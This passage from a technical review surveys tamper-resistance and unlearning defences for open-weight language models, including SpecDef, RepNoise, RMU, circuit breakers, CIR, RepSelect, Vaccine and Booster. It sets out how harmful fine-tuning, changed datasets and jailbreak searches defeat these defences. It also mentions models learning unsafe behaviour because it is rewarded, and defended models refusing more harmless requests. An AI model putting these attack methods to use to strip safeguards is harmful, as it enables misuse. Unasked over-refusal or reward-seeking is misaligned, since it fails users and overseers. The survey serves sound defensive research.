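The developer gains little by choosing a larger multiplier M, because the attacker's overhead grows only with the logarithm of M. Raising M from 10⁶ to 10¹² doubles the k needed to reach 100, from 3 to 6. Common number formats for model weights cannot hold values above about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and even at that limit k = 20 would be enough.

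The experiments broadly agree with the theorem. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with one rescaled layer, relearning succeeded at k = 2 for α = 10⁵, k = 3 for α = 10⁶ and k = 4 for α = 10⁹. These values of k reduce the multiplier to between 100 and about 320. Relearning failed whenever the reduced multiplier was 1,000 or more.

Rosati and colleagues then applied SpecDef to all the layers of SmolLM2-360M, a much smaller model, which increased it from 360 million to 876 million parameters. To restore harmful fine-tuning, the attacker had to enlarge this model by a factor of about 4 for α = 10⁵, 6 for 10⁶ and 10 for 10⁷. In the last case it had 4.99 billion parameters, only 5.7 times 876 million, so the factor of 10 seems to exclude some layers. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the average training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The attack still needed only modest hardware for a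 model of this size.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the computation an attacker needs, so a method that needs less may exist. One does exist for SpecDef itself, because Rosati and colleagues did not try to hide the changes and acknowledge that an attacker who recognises them can reverse them more directly. The theorem also covers versions that conceal the rescaling.

The theorems do not prove Rosati and colleagues' broader conclusion that any defence based on slowing convergence is open to this attack. The paper also identifies trapping the attacker in a poor local minimum and moving the weights further from a harmful solution as ways to slow training. It rejects both methods by citing earlier evidence that they work badly, but does not prove that they must fail. The limit theorems also do not directly cover TAR, whose weight matrices have ordinary singular values.

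The ability to rescale a model without changing its outputs also means that a measure of how much information the model contains about harmful material cannot, on its own, guarantee slow relearning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that rescaling can change how fast a model trains while leaving the amount of information the same. The paper gives an example in which the weights contain no information about the training data and the activations contain none about the correct answers, yet one gradient step is enough to restore the capability.

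### Safety without an adversary

Rosati and colleagues recommend SpecDef for their safety regime, where misuse is accidental, but not for their security regime. A company might accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it for customer service, or a model might learn unsafe behaviour during training because it earns a high reward. With a large enough SpecDef multiplier, such training would probably fail visibly before it produced a usable model.

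This protection also blocks the work that the company wanted to do. The company could choose another model or remove SpecDef. If it removed SpecDef, it would be acting much like an attacker, although it meant no harm.

In the security regime, Rosati and colleagues expect SpecDef to deter only attackers with little skill or money, and they say it would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons. For stronger guarantees, they suggest methods outside the training process, such as encryption or hardware that can verify which software it is running.

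## Turning harmful activations into noise: RepNoise

RepNoise uses harmful text to reshape a model's activations, whereas SpecDef uses no text and changes how fast the model trains. Rosati and colleagues proposed RepNoise in 2024, two years before SpecDef. They started from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves a model's harmful abilities in place and only bypasses them, which would explain why a little fine-tuning brings back harmful behaviour. RepNoise tries to remove the information behind those abilities from every layer.

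### The three terms of the loss

The developer needs pairs of examples, in which the same harmful question has a harmful answer and a refusal. With ℓᵣ as the loss on refusals and ℓₐ as the loss on harmful answers, the objective is

L(θ) = ℓᵣ(θ) + a ℓ_noise(θ) − b log ℓₐ(θ).

The refusal term keeps the model refusing. It also has to preserve general ability, because the other two terms do nothing to protect it.

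The last term raises the loss on harmful answers, averaged over all layers. RepNoise computes each layer's loss by feeding that layer's activations straight into the model's output layer, which turns activations into word probabilities. Raising the average makes harmful answers hard to predict from any layer. As in SEAM, the logarithm stops this term from dominating the others.

The noise term measures how far the activations on harmful answers are from Gaussian noise, again averaged over the layers. Both this term and the harmful loss skip the words that the harmful answer and the refusal have in common, mainly the question, because the model still has to understand a harmful question to refuse it.

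In the main experiments, one of the weights a and b was 1 and the other was 0.001, but the paper is inconsistent about which. Its main equation applies 0.001 to the harmful loss, while its algorithm applies it to the noise term.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

RepNoise measures the distance to noise with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions using samples from each. It needs a kernel k(x, y), a similarity score that is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. RepNoise uses Gaussian kernels of several widths. With a width of 1, the kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2). For activations x and noise samples y,

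MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y).

Suppose each activation is a single number and the noise samples are −1 and 1. If the activations are 2 and 3, the average similarity is 0.80 among the activations, 0.57 among the noise samples and 0.19 between the two groups, so MMD² is about 0.80 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.19 = 0.99. Moving the activations to 0 and 1 lowers MMD² to 0.20. If both activations are 0, their average matches that of the noise, but MMD² is still 0.35 because they aren't spread out as the noise is. MMD² reaches zero when the activations are −1 and 1.

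### The information-theoretic argument

The mutual information between a text X and the activations Z is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z),

where H is entropy. If X is one of two equally likely texts, H(X) is 1 bit. Activations that differ between the two texts carry 1 bit of information about X, and activations that are always the same carry none.

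A network computes its activations from the text and its output Ŷ from the activations. The data-processing inequality states that

I(X; Ŷ) ≤ I(X; Z),

so later layers cannot restore information that the activations have lost. If the activations on harmful text followed the same Gaussian distribution whatever the text was, I(X; Z) would be zero. The model could not then fit its answer to the request.

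To connect this with training, Rosati and colleagues adapt a formula by Achille, Mbeng and Soatto for the probability that training moves a model from weights θ₀ to weights θ*. In the simplified version, one factor is e^{ℓₐ(θ₀) − ℓₐ(θ*)}, and another shrinks as the gradients along the route grow. According to their theorem, the starting weights with the least mutual information I(X; Z) also minimise this probability. They argue in the proof that less information means a higher harmful loss, which means larger gradients and a harder route. *GIFT* (2025) applies the noise term and the mutual-information argument to image generators.

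### Gaps between the argument and the method

The MMD term compares noise with the activations on a whole batch of texts, but the argument holds only if the activations on each text look like the same noise. If one harmful text always produces an activation of −1 and another always produces 1, MMD² in the example above is zero, even though the activation identifies the text exactly and carries 1 bit of information about it.

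The theorem has problems too. As written, the formula's first factor grows with the starting loss. If the final loss is 1, raising the starting loss from 3 to 5 multiplies the factor by about 7.4, but the proof treats this change as lowering the probability. The simplified formula also omits the randomness of training and a term that depends on curvature, which Rosati and colleagues acknowledge could matter a great deal. In the formula, large gradients hinder the attacker, whereas BECON relies on small ones.

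Even without these problems, the argument would not bound the number of steps an attacker needs. I(X; Z) describes the activations at the released weights, and the attacker's first step changes those weights. The data-processing inequality still holds for the new activations, but it does not limit how much information they contain.

In the two-weight network, the information can return in one training step. Suppose the input x is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the attacker wants the output to equal the input. At u = 1 and w = 0, the activation z = wx is always 0, so it carries no information about the input. The slope of the loss is 0 for u and −1 for w, so one step at a learning rate of 1 raises w to 1. The activation then equals the input and carries 1 bit of information about it, and the loss is zero.

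The SpecDef paper by Rosati and colleagues uses two standard results on the number of steps, and neither includes a term for the information in the activations.

### Results on Llama-2 and Qwen

The main experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat. The developer trained it for one epoch on 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The attacker then trained it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples. The table shows the average harmfulness score, in per cent, that a classifier gave the model's answers.

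| Training before release | No attack | 1,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 examples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5 | 47 | 74 | 74 | 73 |
| Extra refusal training | 5 | 75 | 76 | 76 | 74 |
| Refusals and raised harmful loss, no noise | 5 | 26 | 70 | 77 | 77 |
| RepNoise | 5 | 8 | 12 | 11 | 12 |

This was the best case for the defender, who trained on the same examples as the attacker. RepNoise also worked when the defender left one of five kinds of harm, such as violence or crime, out of the training data and the attacker trained on 1,000 examples of that kind. Harmfulness reached at most 14%, compared with 40% to 81% for the undefended model.

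On Llama-2-13B-chat and four Qwen models, harmfulness stayed at or below 12% in the same attacks. Some of the very low scores came from models that had started to write nonsense. SEAM models do this too, but RepNoise has no term designed to cause it.

The released Llama-2-7B model lost little ability. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 46% to 45%, and it learned five harmless tasks about as well as the original. But it became more cautious, fully complying with 71% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 88%.

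### How deep the change has to go

Rosati and colleagues attribute the protection to the depth of the defence. They repeated the defence with some of the model's 32 layers frozen, so the developer's training could not change them. The table shows harmfulness after three attacks, again in per cent.

| Layers frozen during the defence | 1,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 examples, 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
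|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| 20 to 31 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| 10 to 20 | 13 | 55 | 56 |
| 0 to 10 | 73 | 73 | 72 |

The defence needs to change the early layers, and changing the middle layers matters against all but the weakest attack. The results are less consistent near the output. Freezing only the last layer let the 10,000-example attack reach 67%, but freezing the last dozen layers made almost no difference.

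### Whether lost information explains the protection

Removing one term of the loss at a time directly tests the theory. Under the strongest attack in the main experiment, harmfulness was 12% with the full loss and 71% without the noise term. Without the term that raises the harmful loss, it was 74%, as bad as with no defence. In a weaker attack, with 1,000 examples at 3 × 10⁻⁵, harmfulness was 77% without that term, compared with 47% for the undefended model. So pushing activations towards noise helped only when combined with a higher harmful loss. Rosati and colleagues suggest that noise alone may remove irrelevant detail, making the activations easier to learn from.

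They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activations whether a text is harmful. For the model in the main results, the probes were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than for the undefended model, which was not a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. An earlier version, which used a value of 4 for the setting that was later 0.001, lowered probe accuracy more clearly, but its harmfulness reached 65% under the strongest attack, compared with 12% for the main model.

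These probes test only whether harmful text can be recognised as harmful, which a model must be able to do in order to refuse. They could miss a loss of the details needed for a harmful answer. Still, the version with less measurable information was easier to attack, the opposite of what we would expect from the theory.

### Limits that the designers report

Rosati and colleagues found several ways to overcome RepNoise:

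- With 10,000 examples, raising the learning rate to 3 × 10⁻⁴ brought harmfulness to 74%. A second pass through the data also worked at 8 × 10⁻⁵ and above.
- A change of dataset was enough even when the subject was similar. After training on 100 examples based on HEx-PHI questions, a model defended with BeaverTails reached 74%, whereas the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples reached only 6%. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI examples to the defence reduced the 74% to 1%.
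- A model defended with BeaverTails had no protection against training on toxic text. At the lowest learning rate its toxicity reached 63%, compared with 40% for the undefended model.

The defence is also sensitive to the random seed and training settings. The main results come from a single seed, and with two other seeds the strongest attack reached 75% and 77%. Doubling the developer's learning rate, or training for two passes instead of one, gave similarly poor results.

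### Removed or only concealed

A survey by Li and colleagues classes RepNoise among defences that eliminate harmful representations. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) sets a stricter standard for elimination, based on the weights. For example, unlearning has removed whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949 only if the final weights would have been the same, apart from chance variation in training, had the true answer been the other year. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer must be zero.

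Probes cannot establish this because they read activations. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, even though carefully written prompts can still extract the knowledge. Ordinary relearning tests are also ambiguous, since the attacker may be teaching the model the facts from scratch.

Deeb and Roger therefore divide the facts the model was meant to forget into groups that give no clues about one another. The attacker trains the model on some groups and then tests it on another. Any facts it recovers from that group must still have been in the weights. On Llama-3-8B, they tested RMU and two other unlearning methods that left most other knowledge intact. For facts from the model's original training, the treated models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the untreated model reached after the same fine-tuning. A RepNoise model recovered as much as the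 original once they had searched widely for good training settings, which suggests that RepNoise had hidden the knowledge.

However, two of the three methods allowed a recovery of less than 35% for made-up birthdays that the model had learned in a short extra round of training. Tests on newly taught facts can therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) also found that unlearning can hide knowledge without erasing it. It used five unlearning methods to reduce a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on chosen facts to 0%. Fine-tuning on 10% or 30% of those facts then restored much of the model's accuracy on the rest.

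In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) estimated how much information the activations of the original and treated models share about whether a text belongs to the material to be forgotten. The maximum is 1 bit. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the estimate was 0.41 bits after raising the loss on that material, 0.08 after RMU and 0.002 after retraining from scratch without it. Across three model families, models that retained more of this information were more vulnerable to fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71.

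This gives some support to the idea behind RepNoise, although Goel and colleagues did not test RepNoise itself. Their main measurements concern fictitious authors that the models had learned about through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that tests on this kind of knowledge can make a method look more effective than it is. Their estimate is also a lower bound on the information that remains, so a low value does not show that the information is gone. RMU had the lowest value of the five unlearning methods they compared, yet in TAR's biosecurity tests fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed.

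## Redirecting harmful activations: RMU and Representation Rerouting

RepNoise is meant to make the activations on harmful text look like random noise. RMU instead pushes them towards one fixed vector, and Representation Rerouting turns them away from their original direction. Neither RMU nor Representation Rerouting was designed to withstand fine-tuning, but later papers use both as standard activation-space baselines.

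### RMU

Li and colleagues developed RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) alongside the WMDP benchmark. The developer chooses one layer and draws a random vector u of length 1, which stays the same throughout training. Let h(t) be the layer's activation on a token t, and h₀(t) the original model's activation on the same token. The loss has two terms:

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − cu‖² over hazardous text

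L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over ordinary text

The developer minimises L_forget + αL_retain. If L_forget reached zero, every hazardous token would produce the same activation. As with RepNoise, this would hold only until the attacker's first training step.

The number c sets the length of the target vector. An earlier version of the method steered activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues then found that random directions worked equally well, because the benefit came from making the activations longer. They suggest that later layers process these long activations poorly.

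RMU changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory. Li and colleagues used layer 7 in two models and layer 15 in the third. The hazardous text came from biology papers and GitHub, and the ordinary text from Wikipedia. The table shows scores before and after RMU, as percentages except for MT-Bench, the conversation test.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
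|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7, 31.2 | 44.0, 28.2 | 58.1, 57.1 | 7.33, 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3, 30.7 | 49.7, 29.0 | 72.6, 70.6 | 7.65, 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8, 34.0 | 52.0, 30.8 | 68.2, 67.1 | 8.30, 8.17 |

RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU accuracy only slightly, but accuracy in subjects close to the hazardous material fell more, from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology and from 65.0% to 45.0% on computer security. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing text that might have protected these subjects, but RMU worked better with unrelated text, which did not reteach the hazardous material. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing all activation features alike and proposes a more selective version.

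RMU resisted one attack that does not change the weights. An automated search for adversarial prompts made the original Yi-34B answer two hazardous questions in under 50 steps, while the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500. Li and colleagues intended RMU for closed models, whose developers can apply unlearning just before deployment. When they fine-tuned a model treated with the first version of the method on the cybersecurity text, its WMDP score recovered. They acknowledge that RMU, which changes three layers, may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

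### Representation Rerouting

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted a model to break off when it starts to produce a harmful answer, however the user obtained it. Their method, Representation Rerouting, trains LoRA adapters so that activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original ones. With h and h₀ as before, its two terms are

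L_reroute = max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text

L_retain = ‖h − h₀‖ on ordinary text.

The maximum stops training from pushing the cosine below zero. Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's loss in this set-up, but training did not converge.

During training, weight shifts from the rerouting term to the retain term. At step t of T, the rerouting term has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the retain term has weight αt/2T. For Llama-3-8B, α was 10 and T was 150, so the rerouting weight fell from 10 to 5 while the retain weight rose from 0 to 5. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters in every layer up to 20.

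A model that refuses a request does not produce the activations the method needs to change. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from many of the harmful training examples, leaving only the harmful answers. For Llama-3, they also added refusals to the ordinary text so that the model would keep refusing.

They tested the result on HarmBench in ten settings, including one with no attack. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after rerouting in five of the settings, and the average over all ten.

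| Setting | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8, 4.9 | 12.4, 1.2 |
| Automated search for adversarial prompts | 88.7, 11.2 | 44.5, 2.5 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0, 4.9 | 84.9, 3.3 |
| Attacker optimises the input vectors | 92.1, 15.7 | 80.4, 9.6 |
| Attacker shifts activations as the model runs | 73.7, 6.2 | 91.2, 8.7 |
| Average of ten settings | 76.7, 9.8 | 38.1, 3.8 |

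Llama-3's MT-Bench score barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00, but the model refused 6.2% of ordinary user requests, up from 2.2%. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, overturned the earlier result for optimised input vectors by making a few simple changes to the attack, which then succeeded every time.

None of the ten settings changes the weights, and neither Representation Rerouting nor RMU held up in TAR's fine-tuning tests.

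### From activations to weight gradients

The chain rule helps explain why changing activations gives so little protection against fine-tuning. Suppose a layer multiplies an incoming activation a by a weight matrix W to get y = Wa. Let g be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to y, often called the error signal. The gradient for the weights is then the outer product

∇L(W) = gaᵀ,

whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢaⱼ. If g = (3, −1) and a = (1, 2), its rows are (3, 6) and (−1, −2). For a batch of text, the gradient adds up one such matrix per token.

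A defence that changes a therefore changes the attacker's first gradient. Suppose it changes a to (2, −1), which is at right angles to the original, and g stays the same. The gradient's rows become (6, −3) and (−2, 1). The new gradient is also at right angles to the old one, because the products of their matching entries sum to zero.

This alone doesn't slow the attacker. One step at learning rate η changes the layer's output on the same token by

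−η(gaᵀ)a = −η‖a‖²g.

The formula depends on the length of a, not its direction. Both versions of a have a squared length of 5, so the attacker moves the output equally far in either case. By this formula, RMU's longer activations would speed up the change, but language models normalise activations before most layers, which removes much of that effect.

The defence also does not control the gradients that follow. Consider a two-layer network with an input of 1. Because the input is 1, the first layer's activation equals its weights, w = (1, 0). The second layer has weights v = (1, 0), so the output is v·w = 1, which stands for the harmful answer. The defender reroutes the activation by changing w to (0, 1), and the output falls to 0.

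The attacker then minimises ½(v·w − 1)². The gradient is (−1, 0) for w and (0, −1) for v, so one step at a learning rate of 0.5 gives w = (0.5, 1) and v = (1, 0.5), which restores the output to 1. This step moves w back towards the old activation because the defender left v unchanged. RMU and Representation Rerouting also leave later layers unchanged.

Attacking a real model usually takes more than one step, but neither objective contains a term that limits the gradients during those steps.

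### Choosing the update with activations

By the same formula, a training step on a text with activation a changes the layer's output on a second text with activation b by −η(a·b)g. If the two activations are similar, the output on the second text changes almost as much as the output on the first.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, measured this overlap in a small Llama model. Making the model forget that the capital of France is Paris also weakened its knowledge that the capital of Spain is Madrid 84% as much. They argue that most unlearning damages such shared features, and that an attacker can repair them by training on any related text.

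CIR removes the part that activations share before computing the update. Suppose the activation is (4, 1, 0) for the French fact and (4, 0, 1) for the Spanish one. An ordinary update on the French fact has an effect of 17 on the French fact and 16 on the Spanish one. Removing the shared direction first leaves (0, 1, 0), and the effects become 1 and 0. A larger step can then make up for the weaker effect on the French fact.

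In a real model, the developer finds the shared directions by principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. CIR removes the average and the top 24 directions from the activations, and the average and the top 36 directions from the error signals. It then multiplies the results to get the weight update. CIR changes only the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that store most factual knowledge.

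CIR works with any unlearning loss. Sondej and Yang use one that lowers the dot product between each MLP block's new and original outputs until it reaches zero. They prefer this to the cosine used in Representation Rerouting, because training can lower the cosine by adding a large unrelated vector without removing the original activation. For example, adding (40, −30) to (3, 4) gives (43, −26). Its cosine with (3, 4) is only 0.10, but their dot product is 25, the same as before the addition, so the original activation is still fully present. Consistent with this, Zou and colleagues observed that activations often became much longer after rerouting.

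### CIR's robustness and cost

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP facts. For the attack, they fine-tuned the model on 80% of the facts for 100 epochs, then measured accuracy on the other 20%. They stopped CIR once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed Representation Rerouting a rise of 3%. CIR still lowered post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as rerouting did for biology, and 30 times as much for cybersecurity. These ratios are so large because rerouting had almost no effect. Accuracy can fall by at most 100 percentage points, so the factor of 80 means that rerouting lowered biology accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

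CIR took 2.2 seconds per biology fact and 1.2 per cybersecurity fact on one A100 graphics processor, and used up to 48 gigabytes of ordinary memory to store activations and error signals. A whole run took about five minutes including evaluation, compared with 16 and 45 minutes for rerouting.

However, the developer has to know which facts to remove. Sondej and Yang trained on three short paraphrases of each WMDP question, whereas Li and colleagues deliberately developed RMU without using the questions. Sondej and Yang estimate that real biological and cyber safety would require removing orders of magnitude more facts, and note that publishing a list of them would be dangerous. They also expect CIR to work less well on tendencies such as deception, whose activations may be common across many texts.

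### Avoiding the directions that recover fastest

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested RMU, CIR and their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), on the same model. MCU removes the directions of greatest variation from the activations before computing the loss, while CIR filters the update afterwards. The attacker again trained on 80% of the facts, and the table shows percentage accuracy on the remaining 20%. "MLP loss" is Sondej and Yang's dot-product loss. The last column gives MMLU for the cybersecurity and biology models.

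| Method | Cyber, before attack | Cyber, after | Biology, before attack | Biology, after | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 52.8, 45.5 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 27.9 | 47.6 | 64.1, 63.7 |
| MLP loss | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 61.8, 58.7 |
| MLP loss with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 65.0, 64.8 |
| MLP loss with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.7, 64.5 |

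Filtering the update preserved general knowledge with either loss, but on these two subjects it increased resistance to the attack much more with the MLP loss than with RMU. On a third dataset of historical dates, it also made RMU much more resistant, lowering accuracy after the attack from 64.3% to 37.4%.

Xiao and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model in which the network is linear in its weights. If activations have variance σ² along some direction, the share of the unlearning that T attack steps reverse in that direction is about

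1 − exp(−kσ²T),

where k is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time the attacker has reversed 99% of the change in the first, only about 4.5% of the change in the second has gone. With 100 times as many steps, the second would also reach 99%, so this formula predicts a delay. Xiao and colleagues also argue that gradients in low-variance directions tend to cancel out across a batch, which would make recovery difficult even in long attacks.

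*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly proposes predicting resistance to relearning by whether unlearning changes the weights that matter most for the hazardous text and spares those that matter for other text. The overall distance the weights move can be a misleading predictor.

### RepSelect and its bound

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tested CIR's successor, *RepSelect*, on three models and five datasets. It adds up the weight gradients over all the hazardous text, shrinks the largest components of the total and applies the result in a single update. A run takes 5 to 20 minutes. RepSelect doesn't fit neatly into the activation-space family, because it uses an ordinary prediction loss. It also calculates the gradients with a temporary LoRA adapter, whose training on the hazardous text resembles a short simulated attack.

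After relearning, Llama-3.1-8B gave each token of the correct biology answers an average probability of 3.8% with RepSelect, compared with 14.8% with the unlearning method NPO and 16.8% with no unlearning. An attacker who knew about the defence and trained only in the low-variance directions did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, reaching 2.7%.

RepSelect did less to remove a harmful tendency. It lowered the post-attack probability per token by 13% on answers that encourage animal abuse. Sondej and colleagues point out that this leaves a 50-token answer with about 0.1% of its original probability. But that figure applies to one exact wording, and the model could still give a harmful answer in other words.

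Sondej and colleagues also prove a result about where an attacker's update falls. Let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the singular values of the hazardous-text gradient for one layer, from largest to smallest. If the defender changes nothing along the top k directions, the share of the attacker's squared update that overlaps with the defender's directions is

(σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + …) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

With singular values of 10, 3 and 1, the share is 9% for k = 1 and 1% for k = 2. The proof assumes that the attacker's whole update is a multiple of the defender's gradient, which is plausible for one step on similar data but not for a long attack. It also bounds only the share, so an attacker who moves ten times as far in the same direction undoes ten times as much of the defence without changing the share.

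## Resisting small changes: Vaccine in activations, Booster and sharpness-aware unlearning in weights

RMU and Representation Rerouting change a model's activations but do nothing to keep them there during later training. Another group of defences assumes that fine-tuning will shift the model somewhat, and trains it to stay safe under the most damaging shift of a limited size. The developer minimises

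max L(θ, δ) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ,

where L is a loss that is low when the model behaves safely and the radius ρ limits the size of the change. In Vaccine, δ changes the activations. In sharpness-aware unlearning, it changes the weights. Booster also considers the worst small weight change, but penalises how much the attacker gains from it.

Finding the exact worst change would take a lot of computation, so all three methods approximate the loss as linear near the current point. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the quantity that changes, a small change δ raises the loss by about g·δ. Among changes of length ρ, this rise is largest when δ points along g, so the worst change is ρg/‖g‖, which raises the loss by about ρ‖g‖.

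Changes of the same size can raise the loss by different amounts in activation space and weight space. In the two-weight network from the first section, with u = 1, w = 2 and x = 1, the activation z and the loss are both 2. The worst activation change of size 0.1 raises z to 2.1 and the loss to about 2.21. The gradient for the weights is (4, 2), so the worst weight change of size 0.1 is about (0.089, 0.045), which raises the loss to about 2.48.

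### Vaccine

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on film reviews mixed with harmful examples, then measured how far its activations on the safety data had moved. With a larger share of harmful examples, the activations moved further and the model became more harmful. Huang et al. infer that this drift breaks the safety training, although the additional harmful examples could cause both effects separately.

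Vaccine trains on harmful requests paired with safe answers and needs no harmful answers. It adds a shift εₗ to the activations of each layer l and limits the combined length of all the shifts to ρ. If gₗ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's activations, the worst shifts are

εₗ = ρgₗ / ‖(g₁, …, g_L)‖.

More sensitive layers receive larger shifts. For example, if two layers have gradients of length 3 and 4 and ρ = 2, their shifts have lengths 1.2 and 1.6.

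Each update takes two passes. The first computes the shifts, and the second runs the same batch with the shifts added and uses the resulting gradient to update the weights. The released model runs without any shifts.

Huang and colleagues simulated a fine-tuning service where the user submitted 1,000 examples. When 5% were harmful, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 42.8% of harmful requests with Vaccine and 52.6% with ordinary refusal training. When 20% were harmful, the rates were closer, at 56.6% and 60.0%. With no harmful examples they were already 42.4% and 48.6%, so neither model was very safe to begin with.

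The direction of the shifts matters. With ρ = 10, Vaccine reduced harmful answers to 44.2%, and the model still classified 89.0% of reviews correctly. Random noise strong enough to reduce them to 37.2% left accuracy at 56.4%, not much better than guessing between positive and negative.

### Perturbing fewer layers: T-Vaccine

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, found that shifting every layer worked less well than shifting only the earlier ones. In Llama-2-7B, 14.6% of answers were harmful after an attack when they shifted about the first 20 of the 32 layers, compared with 23.8% when they shifted all 32. The last ten or so layers also had small gradients on harmful answers, which they take as a sign that these layers matter little for safety.

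Their method, T-Vaccine, uses those gradients to choose layers. At regular intervals, the developer measures the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to each layer's activations. A layer's chance of being chosen is proportional to the length of its gradient. Each update draws eight layers by default, applies Vaccine's shifts to them and freezes the rest. Freezing layers also reduces memory use, from 34.3 gigabytes with Vaccine to 23.5 with T-Vaccine.

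The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, by the share of those examples that were harmful.

| Training before fine-tuning | None | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.0 | 14.4 | 30.9 | 71.9 | 79.2 |
| Vaccine | 1.2 | 9.2 | 23.8 | 45.7 | 59.9 |
| T-Vaccine | 0.8 | 4.4 | 15.0 | 30.3 | 48.3 |

T-Vaccine shifts fewer layers than Vaccine, trains fewer layers at a time and uses 200 harmful examples to choose them. The table does not separate the effects of these three differences.

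### How weight changes relate to activation shifts

An attacker changes weights, so Vaccine helps only if weight changes act like the activation shifts it trains against. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW. Huang and colleagues point out that the output then shifts by ΔW·h. The length of this shift is at most ‖ΔW‖·‖h‖, where ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of ΔW. If ‖ΔW‖ is 0.02 and ‖h‖ is 10, the output shifts by at most 0.2.

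In the other direction, some weight change can produce any shift ε on a single non-zero input. One choice is the rank-one matrix

ΔW = εhᵀ / ‖h‖².

For h = (3, 4) and ε = (0.5, 0), the weight change has rows (0.06, 0.08) and (0, 0). Multiplying it by h gives (0.5, 0), which is ε. So for one input to one layer, a change in weights and a change in activations are interchangeable, though their sizes differ by a factor of ‖h‖.

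With several inputs they are not, because the same ΔW applies to all of them. The matrix above does not shift the input (4, −3), which is at right angles to h, and it shifts −h by (−0.5, 0). No ΔW can shift h and −h in the same direction. Vaccine can shift every example in its own worst direction because it computes each shift from the gradient at that activation.

Full protection against activation shifts would therefore be the stronger property. If a model stayed safe under every combination of shifts up to 0.2 at one layer, and no input to that layer had a norm above 10, it would also stay safe under every ΔW up to 0.02 there. The converse does not hold, so training against activation shifts may make the model less capable by teaching it to resist combinations of shifts that no fine-tuning could produce.

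In practice, Vaccine gives much less than full protection. It trains against only one approximate worst shift per update, and only on its own safety data. Changes to several layers also compound. If the first layer's output moves by 0.2 and the next layer's matrix can stretch vectors threefold, the second output may move by 0.6 even if the second matrix is unchanged. Vaccine shifts all the layers at once, but only within the combined radius.

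### Booster

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, work with weight changes directly. Let f be the loss on safe answers and h the loss on harmful ones. Booster minimises

f(θ) + λ[h(θ) − h(θ − α∇h(θ)/‖∇h(θ)‖)].

The bracketed term is the drop in harmful loss from one harmful training step of length α, so it penalises large harmful gradients, much as BECON's plateau loss does. The penalty does not require the harmful loss to be high. In a test with 10% harmful data, the Booster model started with a lower harmful loss than a model with ordinary refusal training, but its harmful loss fell more slowly and ended higher.

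Each update combines three gradients:

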